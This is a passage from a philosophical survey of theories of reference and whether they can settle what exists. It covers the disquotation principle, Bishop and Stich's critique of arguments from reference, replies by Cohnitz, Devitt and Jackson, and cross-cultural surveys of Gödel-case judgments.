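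David Lewis thought that the analysis of an imprecise everyday concept should itself be imprecise, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis*. His definition of a convention, for example, repeatedly uses "almost everyone". So he would not have regarded the lack of an exact threshold as a defect.

### Whether nature favours some candidates

Fit alone would leave far more indeterminacy than anyone believes in. In *The Inscrutability of Reference*, Williams (2005) discusses arguments that there is no fact about whether "London" refers to London or to Sydney. One way to produce such a result is to swap the two cities, so that "London" refers to Sydney and "is on the Thames" applies to Sydney and to every place on the Thames except London. "London is on the Thames" is still true. If we reinterpret every other predicate in the same way, every sentence keeps its truth value,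 so we cannot reject the new interpretation for making a true sentence false.

Lewis replies that some things and properties are better candidates for reference than others because they are more *natural*, meaning that they reflect real similarities and differences in the world. The property of being on the Thames is more natural than the property of being either Sydney or a place on the Thames other than London. Unnatural things can still be referents. Lewis himself refers to an object made up of some coffee, some ink, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe, but this object is a worse candidate than some others, and there must be a good reason to interpret a word as referring to it. He thinks that the most natural properties are those of fundamental physics, such as charge, and that other properties are less natural the longer their definitions in terms of these. The correct interpretation of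 a language strikes the best balance between making what people say true and giving their words natural referents.

On this view, physicists can discover facts that help to settle what a word refers to, even if the people who use the word don't know those facts. Lewis insists that we don't make a property natural by deciding to treat it as natural, and that what we say and think doesn't by itself settle what we refer to. This partly answers Stich, who saw no reason to prefer reference to its rivals except that our intuitions favour it.

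Naturalness does less to settle disputes about elimination. In result 3, lead is a very natural substance, but the villagers still have to ask whether something that is not alive can be wellbane. Giving naturalness more weight would favour retention, but it might lead us to retain phlogiston too, because electrons are very natural and fit some of what chemists believed about phlogiston. To avoid this, Lewis would have to say that electrons fit too little of what they believed. He admits that the balance between fit and naturalness is vague and accepts that moderate indeterminacy will remain.

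How much remains to be decided also depends on how many good candidates there are for a term's meaning. In *Meaning spaces*, John Norton distinguishes sparse ranges of possible meanings from dense ones, and argues that sparse ranges tend to go with scientific realism and dense ones with antirealism. The chemical elements seem to be a sparse range. Someone who describes lead slightly wrongly is probably still describing lead, since no other element is only slightly different from it. Stretches of DNA are a much denser range. Many overlapping stretches may fit what biologists say about a gene almost equally well, so even after sequencing all of them, biologists may still have to decide where the gene begins and ends.

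## Whether facts about reference can settle what exists

Papineau and Lewis treat "the word 'phlogiston' refers to nothing" and "there is no phlogiston" as interchangeable. Churchland's and Lycan's arguments about belief depend on the same step from reference to existence, as did Stich's 1991 argument that there may be no fact about whether beliefs exist. Later in the 1990s, Stich stopped thinking that we need the right theory of reference to decide whether eliminativism is true, because he doubted that anyone could get from such a theory to a conclusion about what exists. Bishop and Stich set out the reasons in 1998.

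### Three stages and a principle

They call the strategy they object to the "flight to reference". Later writers speak of *arguments from reference*, which have three stages:

1. A philosopher adopts a *substantive account of reference*, one that says which relation between words and things reference consists in. The description theory and the causal-historical theory are both substantive, and so is Kitcher's theory.
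2. She argues that, on this account, a certain term refers to something or to nothing.
3. She draws a conclusion about something other than reference, such as whether a thing exists or whether a statement is true.

Someone can complete the first two stages and still have learned only about a word. An eliminativist who has used the description theory to argue that "is a belief" refers to nothing still needs the *disquotation principle* to conclude that there are no beliefs:

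Something is an F if and only if the predicate "is an F" refers to it.

The principle has an instance for every predicate. For example, something is a pig if and only if "is a pig" refers to it. The principle's name comes from the quotation marks, which appear on only one side. Such instances look too trivial to need a defence. Bishop and Stich accept them, and they agree that a relation that made any of them false could not be reference. They object that philosophers use the principle at the third stage without checking that it holds for the relation they adopted at the first.

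Many relations between words and things do not satisfy the principle. Suppose a word *tags* whatever most often causes people to say it. If people often mistake dogs for wolves, "wolf" might tag dogs. Nobody would conclude that the dogs are wolves, so tagging is not reference. The causal-historical theory is much more refined than this, but its defenders still have to show that it avoids a similar problem for "belief".

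### The dilemma

Bishop and Stich argue that an argument from reference has a gap whether or not the disquotation principle is part of what makes a relation count as reference.

Whether or not the principle is constitutive, the philosopher has to show that her favourite relation makes it true. If the principle is constitutive, she can use it freely at the third stage, but she must show that the relation satisfies it before claiming at the first stage that the relation is reference. If it is not constitutive, she can call the relation "reference" without showing this, but she must show it before using the principle at the third stage, because the principle might be false of that relation. Bishop and Stich do not claim that this is impossible, but they know of nobody who has tried and have no idea how one would begin.

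Suppose again that human memory works like Network A, and that one state in Inspector Clouseau's head stores what he knows about both the hotel and the train. That state is a belief if Lycan's causal-historical relation satisfies the disquotation principle, but it is not a belief if the eliminativist's relation does. These conclusions contradict each other, so at most one of the relations satisfies the principle. Perhaps neither does, since philosophers have proposed many others.

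A correct theory of reference has to link "is a belief" to all beliefs and to nothing else. Anyone who doesn't know whether the state in Clouseau's head is a belief cannot check directly whether a theory does this. That makes it hard to find out which theory of reference is correct, as Stich once thought eliminativists and their opponents should do.

### From reference to truth

Kitcher used his theory of reference to draw conclusions about truth rather than existence. He was answering Larry Laudan, who had listed successful theories whose central terms, such as "phlogiston", we now think referred to nothing. Opponents of scientific realism use such lists in the *pessimistic induction*, the argument that today's successful theories are probably false because so many successful past theories were.

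Kitcher replied that people who held those theories often stated truths in their own vocabulary. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, thought that light waves travelled through an invisible medium, the ether, but they rarely used the ether itself to explain or predict anything. Kitcher accepted that the ether does not exist, but argued that their term "light wave" sometimes referred to electromagnetic waves.

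Bishop and Stich test this reply on one of Priestley's statements, which they tidy up slightly:

1. Priestley said, "Dephlogisticated air supports combustion better than ordinary air", meaning the gas he had just made.
2. On that occasion, "dephlogisticated air" referred to oxygen.
3. Oxygen supports combustion better than ordinary air.
4. So what Priestley said was true.

Kitcher needs a further principle, because none of the premises specifies what makes a statement true. The principle is roughly that a statement of the form "*a* is F" is true if and only if "*a*" refers on that occasion to something that "is F" applies to. Kitcher has not shown that his relation satisfies this principle, though the principle looks as obvious as disquotation. The table compares his relation with two simpler ones. One links the phrase to whatever fits Priestley's definition, and the other to the gas in Priestley's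 first samples.

| What Priestley meant by "dephlogisticated air" | Definition only | Samples only | Kitcher's relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gas he had just made | nothing | oxygen | oxygen |
| Air without the substance that burning bodies emit | nothing | oxygen | nothing |

If we put each relation into the truth principle, Priestley's statement is true wherever the table has "oxygen" and not true wherever it has "nothing". Each of the three relations makes a different set of his statements true, so at most one relation can satisfy the principle.

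Kitcher's column seems the most sensible, largely because we already think that Priestley said something true about the gas in his jar. A defender who counts this in the theory's favour is using a judgement about truth to support a theory of reference, whereas Kitcher wanted the theory to support the judgement.

### The comparison with Neptune

Kitcher suggested a reply, which Bishop and Stich discuss. Scientists often infer from evidence that something exists, and then infer something further about it. In the early nineteenth century astronomers found that Uranus was not following its predicted path, and by 1836 most of them suspected another planet beyond it. In the 1840s John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier independently calculated roughly where that planet would be. Adams also predicted that it would look at least as bright as a star of the ninth magnitude (fainter stars have higher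 numbers). Le Verrier wrote to Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory. On the evening the letter arrived, 23 September 1846, Galle found Neptune, which was of about the eighth magnitude and was not on his charts.

Kitcher's argument seems to have the same structure. He starts from facts about how Priestley used a phrase, infers that the phrase referred to oxygen, and then infers that Priestley's statement was true.

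Bishop and Stich do not object to this kind of reasoning in astronomy, because both of the astronomers' inferences relied on very well-confirmed theories, including Newton's physics. Adams could not just stipulate how bright the planet would be. Kitcher has no comparable theory to show that his relation connects words with things in the way that truth requires, so he faces the same dilemma as before. He has to justify the first inference, that the phrase referred to oxygen, if the truth principle is constitutive of reference, and the second if it is not. Bishop and Stich say that he would not need a well-confirmed theory to do this, and that any cogent argument would be enough.

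Another difference is that if the astronomers had been wrong, they could have found out, as happened with Le Verrier's prediction of Vulcan. It is hard to think of an observation that would show that Kitcher's relation was the wrong one. Chemists can repeat Priestley's experiment and confirm that candles burn better in the gas, but this only confirms the third premise, which nobody doubted.

### Deflationary accounts

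On a *deflationary account of reference*, the disquotation principle is a complete general theory of reference. Paul Horwich defends such an account, as does Hartry Field in his later work. They think we have the word "refers" because it is convenient. For example, a student who has forgotten which particles a lecturer listed can still report that one of the words on the board referred to nothing. On this view, philosophers who look for the relation that all referring words have to their referents are looking for something that does not exist.

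A deflationist can accept the disquotation principle without argument, because she has no other reference relation to test it against. But she cannot use it to find out whether there are beliefs. To show that "is a belief" refers to the state in Clouseau's head, she would first have to show that the state is a belief, which is what Lycan and the eliminativist disagree about.

Price (1998), in *Ramsey, Reference and Reductionism*, finds the same problem in one kind of argument that everything is physical. The argument starts from the premise that every word that refers refers to something physical. On a deflationary account of reference, this premise only restates the conclusion, so the argument needs a substantive account.

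Price then asks how anyone could use the same method to find out what reference is. They would have to show that the word "reference" refers to a particular relation, and to do this they would already need to know which relation reference is. A description theorist would look for the relation that best fits what people believe about reference. A causal-historical theorist would look for the relation that people's use of the word traces back to, and each might well find the relation they already favoured.

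### Cohnitz's defence

Cohnitz argues that arguments from reference are sound in principle and have no missing step. On the description theory, as he understands it, "there are beliefs" means that something satisfies the descriptions people associate with "belief", which is also what it takes for "belief" to refer. So if the theory is true, there are beliefs if and only if "belief" refers, and this needs no separate proof. The same goes for the causal-historical theory. The equivalence would fail only on a quite unusual theory, such as one on which "Pegasus" refers to a winged horse that does not exist.

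This seems to contradict Bishop and Stich's claim that at most one of the competing relations can satisfy the principle. But they hold the meaning of "there are beliefs" fixed and ask which relation matches it, whereas Cohnitz lets each theory interpret that sentence too. On his approach both relations satisfy the principle, but "there are beliefs" means different things on the eliminativist's theory and on Lycan's. The eliminativist denies that anything fits enough of folk psychology, Lycan asserts that people's talk of beliefs traces back to some inner state, and these claims could both be true. The two disagree only if they also disagree about what the sentence means in the language they share.

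Cohnitz is right that if a theory of reference is true of our language, it is true of the word "belief" wherever we use it, including in the sentence "there are beliefs". So someone who had established the description theory for that word would not need a further argument for the disquotation principle. This makes the dilemma less damaging than Bishop and Stich suggest.

However, it means that we have to choose between theories of reference entirely at the first stage. A theory gains no support from satisfying the principle in Cohnitz's way, because its rivals, even the tagging theory, can do so too. If "there are wolves in the valley" meant that the valley contained something that "wolf" tags, the dogs would make it true. We reject the tagging theory because we understand the sentence and know that dogs do not make it true. So we are using our judgements about which things are wolves to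 test a theory of reference.

Cohnitz sees nothing wrong with this. We could test theories of reference on the many words whose application nobody disputes, choose the theory that does best, and apply it to "belief". He reports an objection from Bishop, who asks why we would need a different way of deciding what exists in the hard cases if we already have a good one for the easy cases. Cohnitz answers that hard cases are the ones where the usual way gives no clear result.

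That answer is reasonable, but the easy cases may not help us choose a theory of reference, because the two main ones agree about words like "cat". They disagree about Kripke's Gödel story, but that story is about a person's name, and names may work differently from theoretical terms. The evidence seems weakest for terms from badly mistaken theories, where the choice between theories of reference would matter most.

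Cohnitz also points out that a theory of reference gives only the conditions under which a sentence would be true. Even on the causal-historical theory a term can be empty, as "Vulcan" is, so Lycan needs evidence that people's talk of beliefs traces back to some inner state. On Cohnitz's reading, Lycan expected psychologists to find such a state and did not infer it from his theory of reference. Similarly, Kitcher knew from chemistry that there was oxygen in Priestley's jar. Cohnitz concludes that Bishop and Stich criticised arguments that Lycan and Kitcher never made.

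### Changing the theory and changing the word

In *The pessimistic induction, the flight to reference and the metaphysical zoo*, Bishop (2003) gives another reason to doubt that substantive theories satisfy the disquotation principle. He imagines someone who believes that conscious beings called Gremlins are responsible for light and for beer production in Ecuador. When she asks a friend to draw the shade because the Gremlins are hurting her eyes, we might reasonably interpret her as referring to light, but we would not conclude that there are Gremlins.

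Bishop thinks we have two notions of reference. We use a substantive one to interpret what other people say and a deflationary one to talk about what exists. In the substantive sense, Priestley's "dephlogisticated air" may have referred to oxygen. But if we then apply the disquotation principle, we have to say that dephlogisticated air exists. The same reasoning might commit us to what Bishop calls a "metaphysical zoo" of things that scientists have given up, such as light waves in the ether.

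Cohnitz replies that the zoo appears only if we use a word in two ways at once. If we use "dephlogisticated air" for the gas in Priestley's jar, then "dephlogisticated air exists" means only that oxygen exists, which nobody minds accepting.

An ordinary difference between dialects supports this reply. When an American says that there is a robin on the lawn, "robin" refers to a kind of thrush, but a British visitor uses the word for a different, smaller bird. She can agree that her host's word refers to a bird on the lawn, but she cannot conclude in her own dialect that there is a robin there. She has to translate the word first. The disquotation principle holds for both speakers, as long as each applies it to their own use of the word. Bishop may therefore be wrong that we need two notions of reference, but he is right that we cannot simply adopt another speaker's word to say what exists.

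The same point limits what we can do by adopting a different theory of reference. Suppose a chemist uses "phlogiston" to mean the single substance that all burning bodies give off, and says that phlogiston never existed. She then reads Kripke and decides that the word refers to oxygen.

She may mean that she had been wrong about what her own word "phlogiston" referred to. Phlogiston then existed all along, even when she denied it, if she is right, and never existed if she is wrong. Changing her mind does not affect whether it existed.

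Or she may have started to use "phlogiston" for whatever gas makes things burn. "There is phlogiston" is then true when she says it, but it only means that there is oxygen, which she already believed. What she used to mean by "there was never any phlogiston" is still true.

As long as the use of "phlogiston" stays fixed, adopting another theory of reference does not change what existed. Bishop makes a similar point about the waves that nineteenth-century physicists believed in. Whether those waves exist does not depend on whether physicists called them "light waves" or "burritos".

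If the way people use a word doesn't settle what it refers to, as with "wellbane", they can settle it by choosing a definition, but that doesn't change what exists.

### Arguments that do not mention reference

Bishop suggests finding out whether the ether exists by listing everything that current physics uses to explain light and checking whether any of it is the ether. If none of it is, the ether does not exist. He limits this method to things that scientists posit, because bottle caps exist even though no physicist's list includes them.

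Cohnitz objects that we would need a substantive theory of reference to recognise the ether under another name. But people recognise things under other names without one. A child who learns that "canine" is another word for "dog" does not need a theory of reference to see that there are canines. Bishop adds that if nobody could understand a word without a theory of reference, nobody could understand the theory either.

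Understanding a word may still not be enough to settle whether the things it names exist. Putnam imagined discovering that the things we call cats had always been robots. Bishop knows what "cat" means but is unsure whether cats would then exist. We might be just as unsure whether the state in Clouseau's head was a belief, even if we knew everything about how it worked.

An eliminativist can also argue without mentioning reference. Price distinguishes arguments that depend on reference from an older kind that depends on causes. Lewis once argued that a mental state is whatever has certain causes and effects, that a physical state has them, and that the mental state is therefore that physical state. An eliminativist could similarly argue that a belief is a separate inner state that causes behaviour in a certain way, that people have no such states, and that there are therefore no beliefs. This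 argument is about beliefs from the start, so it needs no step from the word "belief" to beliefs themselves. Lycan would reject its first premise, since he thinks a state could be a belief without being separate from the others. He and the eliminativist would then disagree about what it takes to be a belief.

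## Attempts to single out the right reference relation

Michael Devitt and Frank Jackson each wrote a chapter about this problem for *Stich and His Critics* (2009), and Stich replied to both. Both critics think we can say which of the many relations between words and things is the important one. Jackson thinks we need it to settle what exists, but Devitt thinks it is worth studying for other reasons and that we should find out what exists by investigating the world.

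### Starting from the easy cases

Devitt (2009), in *On determining what there isn't*, answered the questions Stich had raised in *Deconstructing the Mind*. One was what a theory of reference has to get right, and Devitt's answer was the nature of reference. He knew this would seem naive, because people think it is hard to say which relation reference is. But he thought we could identify it the same way we identify anything else we want to study.

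According to the passages that Stich quotes, we should begin with undisputed examples, and ask whoever is best at recognising them. For genes or echidnas we would ask scientists. For reference, Devitt doubts that anyone is better than ordinary speakers, who will say that "Jemima" refers to Jemima and that "cat" refers to cats and not to dogs. We then look for what these examples share that other pairs of words and things lack. Some of the original judgments may turn out to be wrong, as people were wrong to count whales as fish. Finally, we should show that the relation is useful to science.

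This differs from describing people's tacit theory of reference, because ordinary speakers supply only the examples. They can recognise cases of reference without knowing what reference is, just as someone can be good at recognising echidnas and know nothing about their anatomy.

Devitt (1997), in *On Determining Reference*, had already explained why this relation is more important than others we could invent. He imagines a relation called reference\*, which links "Nana", the name of his late cat, to a neighbour's dog, and links "cat" to dogs. Suppose a woman near Nana thinks "I love that cat" and strokes her. The fact that the woman's thought refers to Nana helps explain why she stroked Nana, and Nana's presence helps explain why she had the thought. Dogs have nothing to do with either explanation.

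He compares reference to fatherhood. We could define a relation, father\*, that holds between Bill Clinton and Newt Gingrich, but it would not explain anything, whereas fatherhood explains why a father and his child are alike in certain ways. This is a good answer to Stich's 1991 claim that reference differs from its rivals only because our intuitions favour it.

Stich calls the proposal sensible and "initially quite appealing", but he thinks it runs into trouble once we ask which examples to include. We cannot use easy examples like "cat" to choose between the description theory and the causal-historical theory, because both give the right answer. Devitt himself had pointed out that there are other theories. On one kind, roughly, a word or thought refers to what it carries information about, and on another it refers to what it has the biological function of representing. These also give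 the right answer for "cat".

We need cases like Gödel and Twin Earth to choose between the theories, but those cases are controversial. Stich cites evidence that people from different cultures judge the Gödel story differently. If Devitt leaves such cases out, he has too few examples to identify a single relation, and if he includes them, he has to say whose judgments count.

Everyday mistakes might provide less controversial evidence. Kripke remarked that he often used to hear that Einstein's greatest achievement was inventing the atomic bomb. Someone who believes this, and knows nothing else about Einstein, seems to have a false belief about Einstein, not a true belief about whoever did invent the bomb. This example counts against a simple description theory and doesn't rely on an invented story. But a more careful description theorist can add "the man people call 'Einstein'" to the description,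 and then the example no longer counts against the theory. Devitt's point about explaining actions doesn't decide between the theories either, because on both theories the woman was thinking about Nana.

### Two kinds of jade

Devitt also expects different theories to be right for different words. He suggests that a description theory may be right for "bachelor" and "vixen", and he has long defended a causal-historical theory for many others, so reference might be two relations.

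Stich considers whether this would be any worse than what happened with jade. Jewellers picked out certain stones as jade, and scientists found that they were two quite different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Nobody needs to decide which one is really jade. If jewellers disagree about a stone, a mineralogist can test it. It is jade if it is either mineral, and not otherwise.

Stich argues that we have no such test for a word like "phlogiston". Chemists' uses of the word had many causal links to oxygen, much like those between "water" and water. But chemists also associated the word with a description, as people do with "vixen", and nothing fits that description. So "phlogiston" refers to oxygen if it works like "water", and to nothing if it works like "vixen". Studying undisputed examples can teach us that some words work like "water" and others like "vixen", but not which kind "phlogiston"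 is.

We could apply the rule for jade and say that a word refers to anything that either relation links it to. "Phlogiston" would then refer to oxygen. But suppose the only foxes near a village are male, and the villagers mistake them for vixens and regularly call them "vixens". On this rule, their word might refer to male foxes as well as female ones, which is absurd. Causal links between a word and a thing are not always enough to make the word refer to that thing, so we still need to know when they are enough.

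Devitt could look for the answer in how people react to discovering a mistake. If the villagers found out that their foxes were male, they would say they had never seen a vixen. When chemists found out that water was a compound, they went on calling it water. Kirwan, who had once identified phlogiston with hydrogen, accepted Lavoisier's chemistry in 1791. He announced that he was abandoning phlogiston, not that it had turned out to be oxygen. This suggests that "phlogiston" worked more like "vixen", though Kirwan may also have wanted to show that he had changed sides.

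Devitt has since studied how particular words work. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists a paper with Brian Porter on two sorts of biological kind terms, exemplified by "rice" and "Rio de Janeiro myrtle". So Stich is right that Devitt did not say in his proposal how to classify "phlogiston", but Stich has not shown that nobody could classify it. "Belief" is harder to classify because most people have not yet had to react to the discovery that folk psychology is seriously false.

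Stich is more pessimistic and is inclined to agree with deflationists that reference has no underlying nature to discover. He adds that even if linguists needed exactly one relation between words and things, someone would still have to show that it satisfies the disquotation principle before using it to decide what exists. This requirement is not a problem for Devitt, who does not want to use the relation that way.

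### The relation that lets us say what we think

Jackson (2009), in *Eliminativism and the Theory of Reference*, accepts Stich's earlier view that if no theory of reference is correct, there is no correct answer about eliminativism. He also accepts that there may be many notions of reference, but he says, in a passage Stich quotes, that for questions about what exists "there had better be a preferred notion in play".

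Jackson offers a way to choose the right reference relation, based on a view of language that goes back to John Locke. People have thoughts that represent how things are, and by convention they use sounds and marks to communicate those thoughts. A language is therefore a kind of code, with a limited number of words that can express an unlimited number of thoughts, so each word has to contribute to many sentences in a regular way. For Jackson, the right reference relation is the one that allows the code to work.

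Suppose a woman tells her neighbour that there is a leak in her attic. He learns what she thinks because "leak" refers to leaks and "attic" to attics. He can understand "There is a bat in the attic" in the same way, even if he has never heard that sentence. We could invent a relation that links "attic" to cellars, but if he relied on it, he would look for the leak in the wrong part of the house.

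This seems a promising way to meet the demand for a relation that satisfies the disquotation principle. If people use "There are leaks" to convey the thought that there are leaks, the relation that explains how they do it has to link "is a leak" to leaks. Jackson therefore has a reason to expect the principle to hold for the relation he chooses.

Stich replies that Jackson's criterion does not help us decide whether beliefs exist. He says he has often gone through the argument for eliminativism silently, supposing that folk psychology is seriously mistaken and then asking himself whether beliefs do not exist or whether they exist and folk psychology is wrong about them. When he does this, he is not using sounds or marks to communicate, so a theory of how sounds and marks refer does not answer his question.

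One might object that he is still thinking in English, so a theory of what English words refer to would also explain what his thoughts are about. Stich is inclined to agree that nobody could think about the posits of folk psychology without using some natural language. But Jackson cannot give this answer without circularity, because he holds that words refer to things because of the thoughts people use them to express.

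This reply succeeds, though it does not show that Jackson has chosen the wrong relation. If Clouseau's memory works like Network A, Lycan will say that Clouseau has beliefs and an eliminativist will say that he does not. Jackson can tell them that "belief" refers to whatever their thoughts about beliefs are about, but they still need to know what those thoughts are about.

Jackson says that thoughts have "(reasonably) determinate contents", which is surely true of the thought about the attic. He could add that what people mean by "belief" depends on how they would classify possible cases, including Clouseau's. Some people would say without hesitation that Clouseau had beliefs, and others would not know what to say. It may be indeterminate whether the second group's thoughts about beliefs apply to him. People's thoughts, as well as their words, would then have the same kind of imprecision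 that Papineau found in theoretical terms.

The criterion also has a problem specific to eliminativism. Jackson explains reference by its role in making people's thoughts public, "most especially beliefs". An eliminativist can say that if there are no beliefs, Jackson has described a code with nothing to convey. Jackson could avoid this by speaking only of inner states that represent how things are, but we would still have to ask whether those states are beliefs.

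### Putting metaphysics first

Devitt (1998), in *Putting Metaphysics First*, argues that we should not use a theory of meaning or reference to work out what exists, because any such theory is just one empirical theory among many, and a rather insecure one at present. He thinks we should begin with the parts of common sense and science that we have most reason to believe, and then look for a theory of language that fits them. He admits that a theory of language could in principle give us reason to revise our views about what exists, but thinks this is very unlikely.

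On this approach, someone can argue that there are no witches without mentioning the word "witch":

1. A witch would have to be someone with magical powers.
2. Nobody has magical powers.
3. So there are no witches.

The first premise is about what a witch would have to be, and the second is about what people can do. Neither mentions reference, so we do not need the disquotation principle.

Wodak describes an argument that starts from the claim that "witch" refers to nothing and concludes that "Hillary is a witch" is false and that nobody should assert it. Devitt would first establish that there are no witches, and so that Hillary is not one, and then conclude that "witch" refers to nothing.

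According to *Reconsidering Devitt on Realism and Truth*, most of Devitt's critics have argued that we must consider language to properly understand the dispute over realism, which is about whether the world exists independently of our minds. Even if they are right about that dispute, we may not need a theory of language to find out whether anyone has magical powers. But Price explains why philosophers so often turn to language. They notice that people use terms whose significance is puzzling, and they want to know what in the world those terms have to do with, so it is natural to ask what the terms refer to.

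### What would count as a belief

The argument about witches is convincing because hardly anyone disputes either premise. We can construct arguments of the same form about phlogiston and belief.

| Supposed thing | What it would have to be | What the world is like | What people still dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witches | people with magical powers | nobody has magical powers | very little |
| Phlogiston | a single substance that all burning bodies give off | there is no such substance | mainly whether phlogiston had to be that |
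| Beliefs | separate inner states that help to cause behaviour | human memory contains no such states | both claims |

Psychologists and neuroscientists can investigate whether human memory contains separate states, but Lycan will still deny that beliefs have to be separate. Devitt's method lets us say that beliefs have to be separate without mentioning the definition of "belief", but we still need a reason to accept that claim.

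Devitt's general method for finding out what it takes to be something is to start with apparently uncontroversial examples and see what is common and peculiar to them. He later proposed using this method for reference itself. It works well for cats, but there are no witches to examine. If we started with the people whom witch-hunters considered obvious examples, we might conclude that witches exist but have no magical powers. To avoid that conclusion, we have to reject all of the examples, which we do because we already think that a witch would need magical powers.

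With beliefs, the method seems to favour retention. Most people would accept that the woman who dialled 999 after seeing a car crash believed that there had been one. If we start with examples like hers and find that her memory works like Network A, we should conclude that beliefs exist but are not separate states. An eliminativist will answer that people once thought they had uncontroversial examples of witches too. Devitt allows us to reject examples after further study, as zoologists did when they stopped counting whales as fish. But zoologists still had many other examples of fish, whereas an eliminativist wants to reject every example of a belief. Devitt's method gives us no way to decide whether to reject all the examples or only change our view of what they have in common.

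We might do better by asking what the supposed things explain. Devitt says it is useful to talk about cats because being a cat explains why an animal purrs. The people accused of being witches did not cause the illnesses and bad harvests they were blamed for. But the woman's inner state does help to explain why she dialled 999, even if it is not separate from her other states. This difference between witches and beliefs is a good reason to keep beliefs.

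However, a memory like Network A would rule out some explanations people give, such as that Clouseau reached his conclusion because of his belief about the train and not his belief about the hotel. Its states would explain only some of what people expected beliefs to explain. Oxygen explains some of what phlogiston was supposed to explain, yet most people still say there was no phlogiston.

Devitt would probably say it is a further empirical question whether such states are beliefs. But to answer it, we would have to say which of the explanations a belief must be able to provide, and it is hard to see how further evidence about the brain could settle that.

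## What surveys of judgments about reference show

Evidence about how people use the word "belief" might tell us what a state must be like to count as a belief, even if more evidence about the brain cannot. Philosophers who relied on their own judgments about imagined cases had assumed that other speakers would agree. In 2004 Stich and three colleagues published the results of putting such cases to students in the United States and Hong Kong.

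### The Gödel question in two countries

In *Semantics, Cross-Cultural Style*, Machery, Mallon and colleagues (2004) predicted that more Westerners than East Asians would side with Kripke, because psychologists had found that East Asians tend to classify things by similarity, while Westerners pay more attention to causes.

They analysed answers from 31 Western students at Rutgers University and 41 Chinese students at the University of Hong Kong, all fluent in English. Each student read four stories in English, two modelled on Kripke's story about Gödel and two on his remarks about Jonah. In one Gödel story, which closely follows Kripke's, John has heard of Gödel only as the author of the incompleteness proof. Students had to say whether John uses the name "Gödel" to talk about the person who really made the discovery or the person who got hold of the manuscript and claimed the work. Each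 answer that agreed with the causal-historical theory scored one point, so each pair of stories had a maximum score of 2.

| Average score out of 2 | Western students | Chinese students |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel stories | 1.13 | 0.63 |
| Jonah stories | 1.23 | 1.32 |

The difference on the Gödel stories was statistically significant, but neither group was close to unanimous. The Western students gave the causal-historical answer about 57 per cent of the time, and the Chinese students about 32 per cent. Mallon and colleagues report that as many as 45 per cent of the Americans sided with the description theory on one story, and that over 30 per cent of the Chinese students sided with Kripke on some stories.

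The Gödel stories have little to do with elimination, because Gödel and Schmidt both exist in them and the name refers to somebody whichever answer a participant gives. The Jonah stories are closer to the question about phlogiston. In one, German students learn that a fierce king called Attila drove out the Romans and founded Germany. The legend actually grew out of stories about Raditra, a gentle nobleman who lived in what is now Poland, but nothing in it is still true of him. Participants had to say whether a German student who talks about Attila is talking about Raditra or about a fictional person.

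The two groups hardly differed on these stories, and more than 60 per cent of the answers in each group favoured the real person. Machery and colleagues suggest that the stories may have been too long and complicated, or that participants thought it uncharitable to interpret someone as talking about nobody. If the second suggestion is right, some of these answers reflect politeness and are weak evidence about reference.

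### When one person's beliefs exist and another's do not

In 2009 the same four philosophers argued that if judgments about reference vary, nobody can use them in the usual way to support an argument from reference. Philosophers could give up on substantive theories of reference, but then they would have no theory to argue from. They could instead give the judgments less weight and choose a theory for its consequences. But someone who adopts the causal-historical theory because it implies that beliefs exist cannot then use it to show that they do.

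Philosophers could instead keep relying on judgments and accept that a word refers differently for people who judge differently. Suppose that folk psychology is seriously false, that Ann's judgments fit the description theory and that Bob's fit the causal-historical theory. On this proposal, Ann's statement "beliefs do not exist" and Bob's statement "beliefs exist" are both true. They don't contradict each other, just as "it is noon" said in New York doesn't contradict "it is not noon" said at the same moment in Paris.

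Mallon and colleagues argue that Ann and Bob do not know which group they belong to, whereas people on the telephone usually know which city they are in. Nationality is a poor guide, because large minorities in both countries judge differently from the majority. To find out, someone would have to question each of them about a great many cases, because each theory has many versions. Even the theory a philosopher accepts is unreliable evidence of how they would judge cases. Before Kripke, nearly all philosophers accepted some description theory, but many would presumably have agreed with him about Gödel if asked. So Ann and Bob cannot tell whether they disagree about beliefs or are talking past each other. Mallon and colleagues find this absurd and conclude that philosophers should give up arguments from reference.

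Ichikawa, Maitra and Weatherson, in *In Defense of a Kripkean Dogma*, reply that people can understand each other without knowing how their words refer. They imagine that in some parts of Melbourne the name "Gödel" refers to Gödel through a causal chain, and in others through the description "the man who proved the incompleteness of arithmetic". A visitor who sees a plaque reading "Gödel lived here" understands it without knowing which part of the city he is in. They add that people associate different descriptions with the same name, so if variation made communication impossible, it would refute the description theory too.

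The plaque is easy to understand because both ways of determining reference pick out the same man. In their reply, *If Folk Intuitions Vary, Then What?*, Machery, Mallon and colleagues (2013) accept the point about communication but observe that philosophers argue about words, such as "belief", for which different theories give different results.

Andow points out in *Intuitions, Disagreement and Referential Pluralism* that reference could depend on the person who assesses a statement instead of the person who makes it. Some philosophers think talk about taste works like this. If Ann says ginger beer is tasty and Bob denies it, he denies exactly what she asserted, and anyone who judges by a single standard of taste will think only one of them is right. If "belief" works the same way, Ann and Bob do disagree about beliefs. But listeners whose judgments fit different theories of reference will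 side with different speakers, so this view preserves the disagreement but doesn't settle who is right.

Andow also says it would not be absurd to call some of these disputes spurious. He means only disputes in which people use a theory of reference to argue about what exists, and these are a small part of philosophy. Calling the dispute spurious seems reasonable when Lycan and an eliminativist accept the same neuroscience, because we already had reason to suspect that they differ only over a word. It would be much less reasonable to say the same of two people who disagree about how human memory works.

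### Whether the Gödel question measures reference

When students say whom John is "talking about", they may not be saying what the name he uses refers to. Kripke drew this distinction. Someone who sees Jones in the distance and mistakes him for Smith might say, "Smith is raking the leaves." In one sense she is talking about Jones, but the name "Smith" still refers to Smith. Ichikawa and colleagues think that many participants may have answered a question about whom John meant rather than what the name refers to.

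One proposed test is to watch what speakers do when they learn the truth. Suppose John says that Gödel was a brilliant mathematician, and then hears that Gödel stole his only proof from Schmidt. If John takes back the claim, he was apparently using the name for the thief. If he insists that it was true all along, because the person who found the proof was brilliant, he was using it for Schmidt. A similar test would be useful for theoretical terms, since chemists such as Kirwan had to do something similar when they gave up the phlogiston theory.

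Ichikawa and colleagues also argue that Kripke hardly needed the Gödel story. Many people know only that Richard Feynman was a famous physicist, which is true of many others, yet they can still use his name to refer to him. Devitt made a similar objection and added that judgments about real cases are more trustworthy than judgments about fanciful ones. Machery and colleagues answer that they were criticising the practice of choosing a theory of reference by consulting judgments, not trying to refute Kripke. Even if the Feynman example refutes one description theory, they say, philosophers still rely on judgments about cases as elaborate as Gödel's to work out the details of a better theory.

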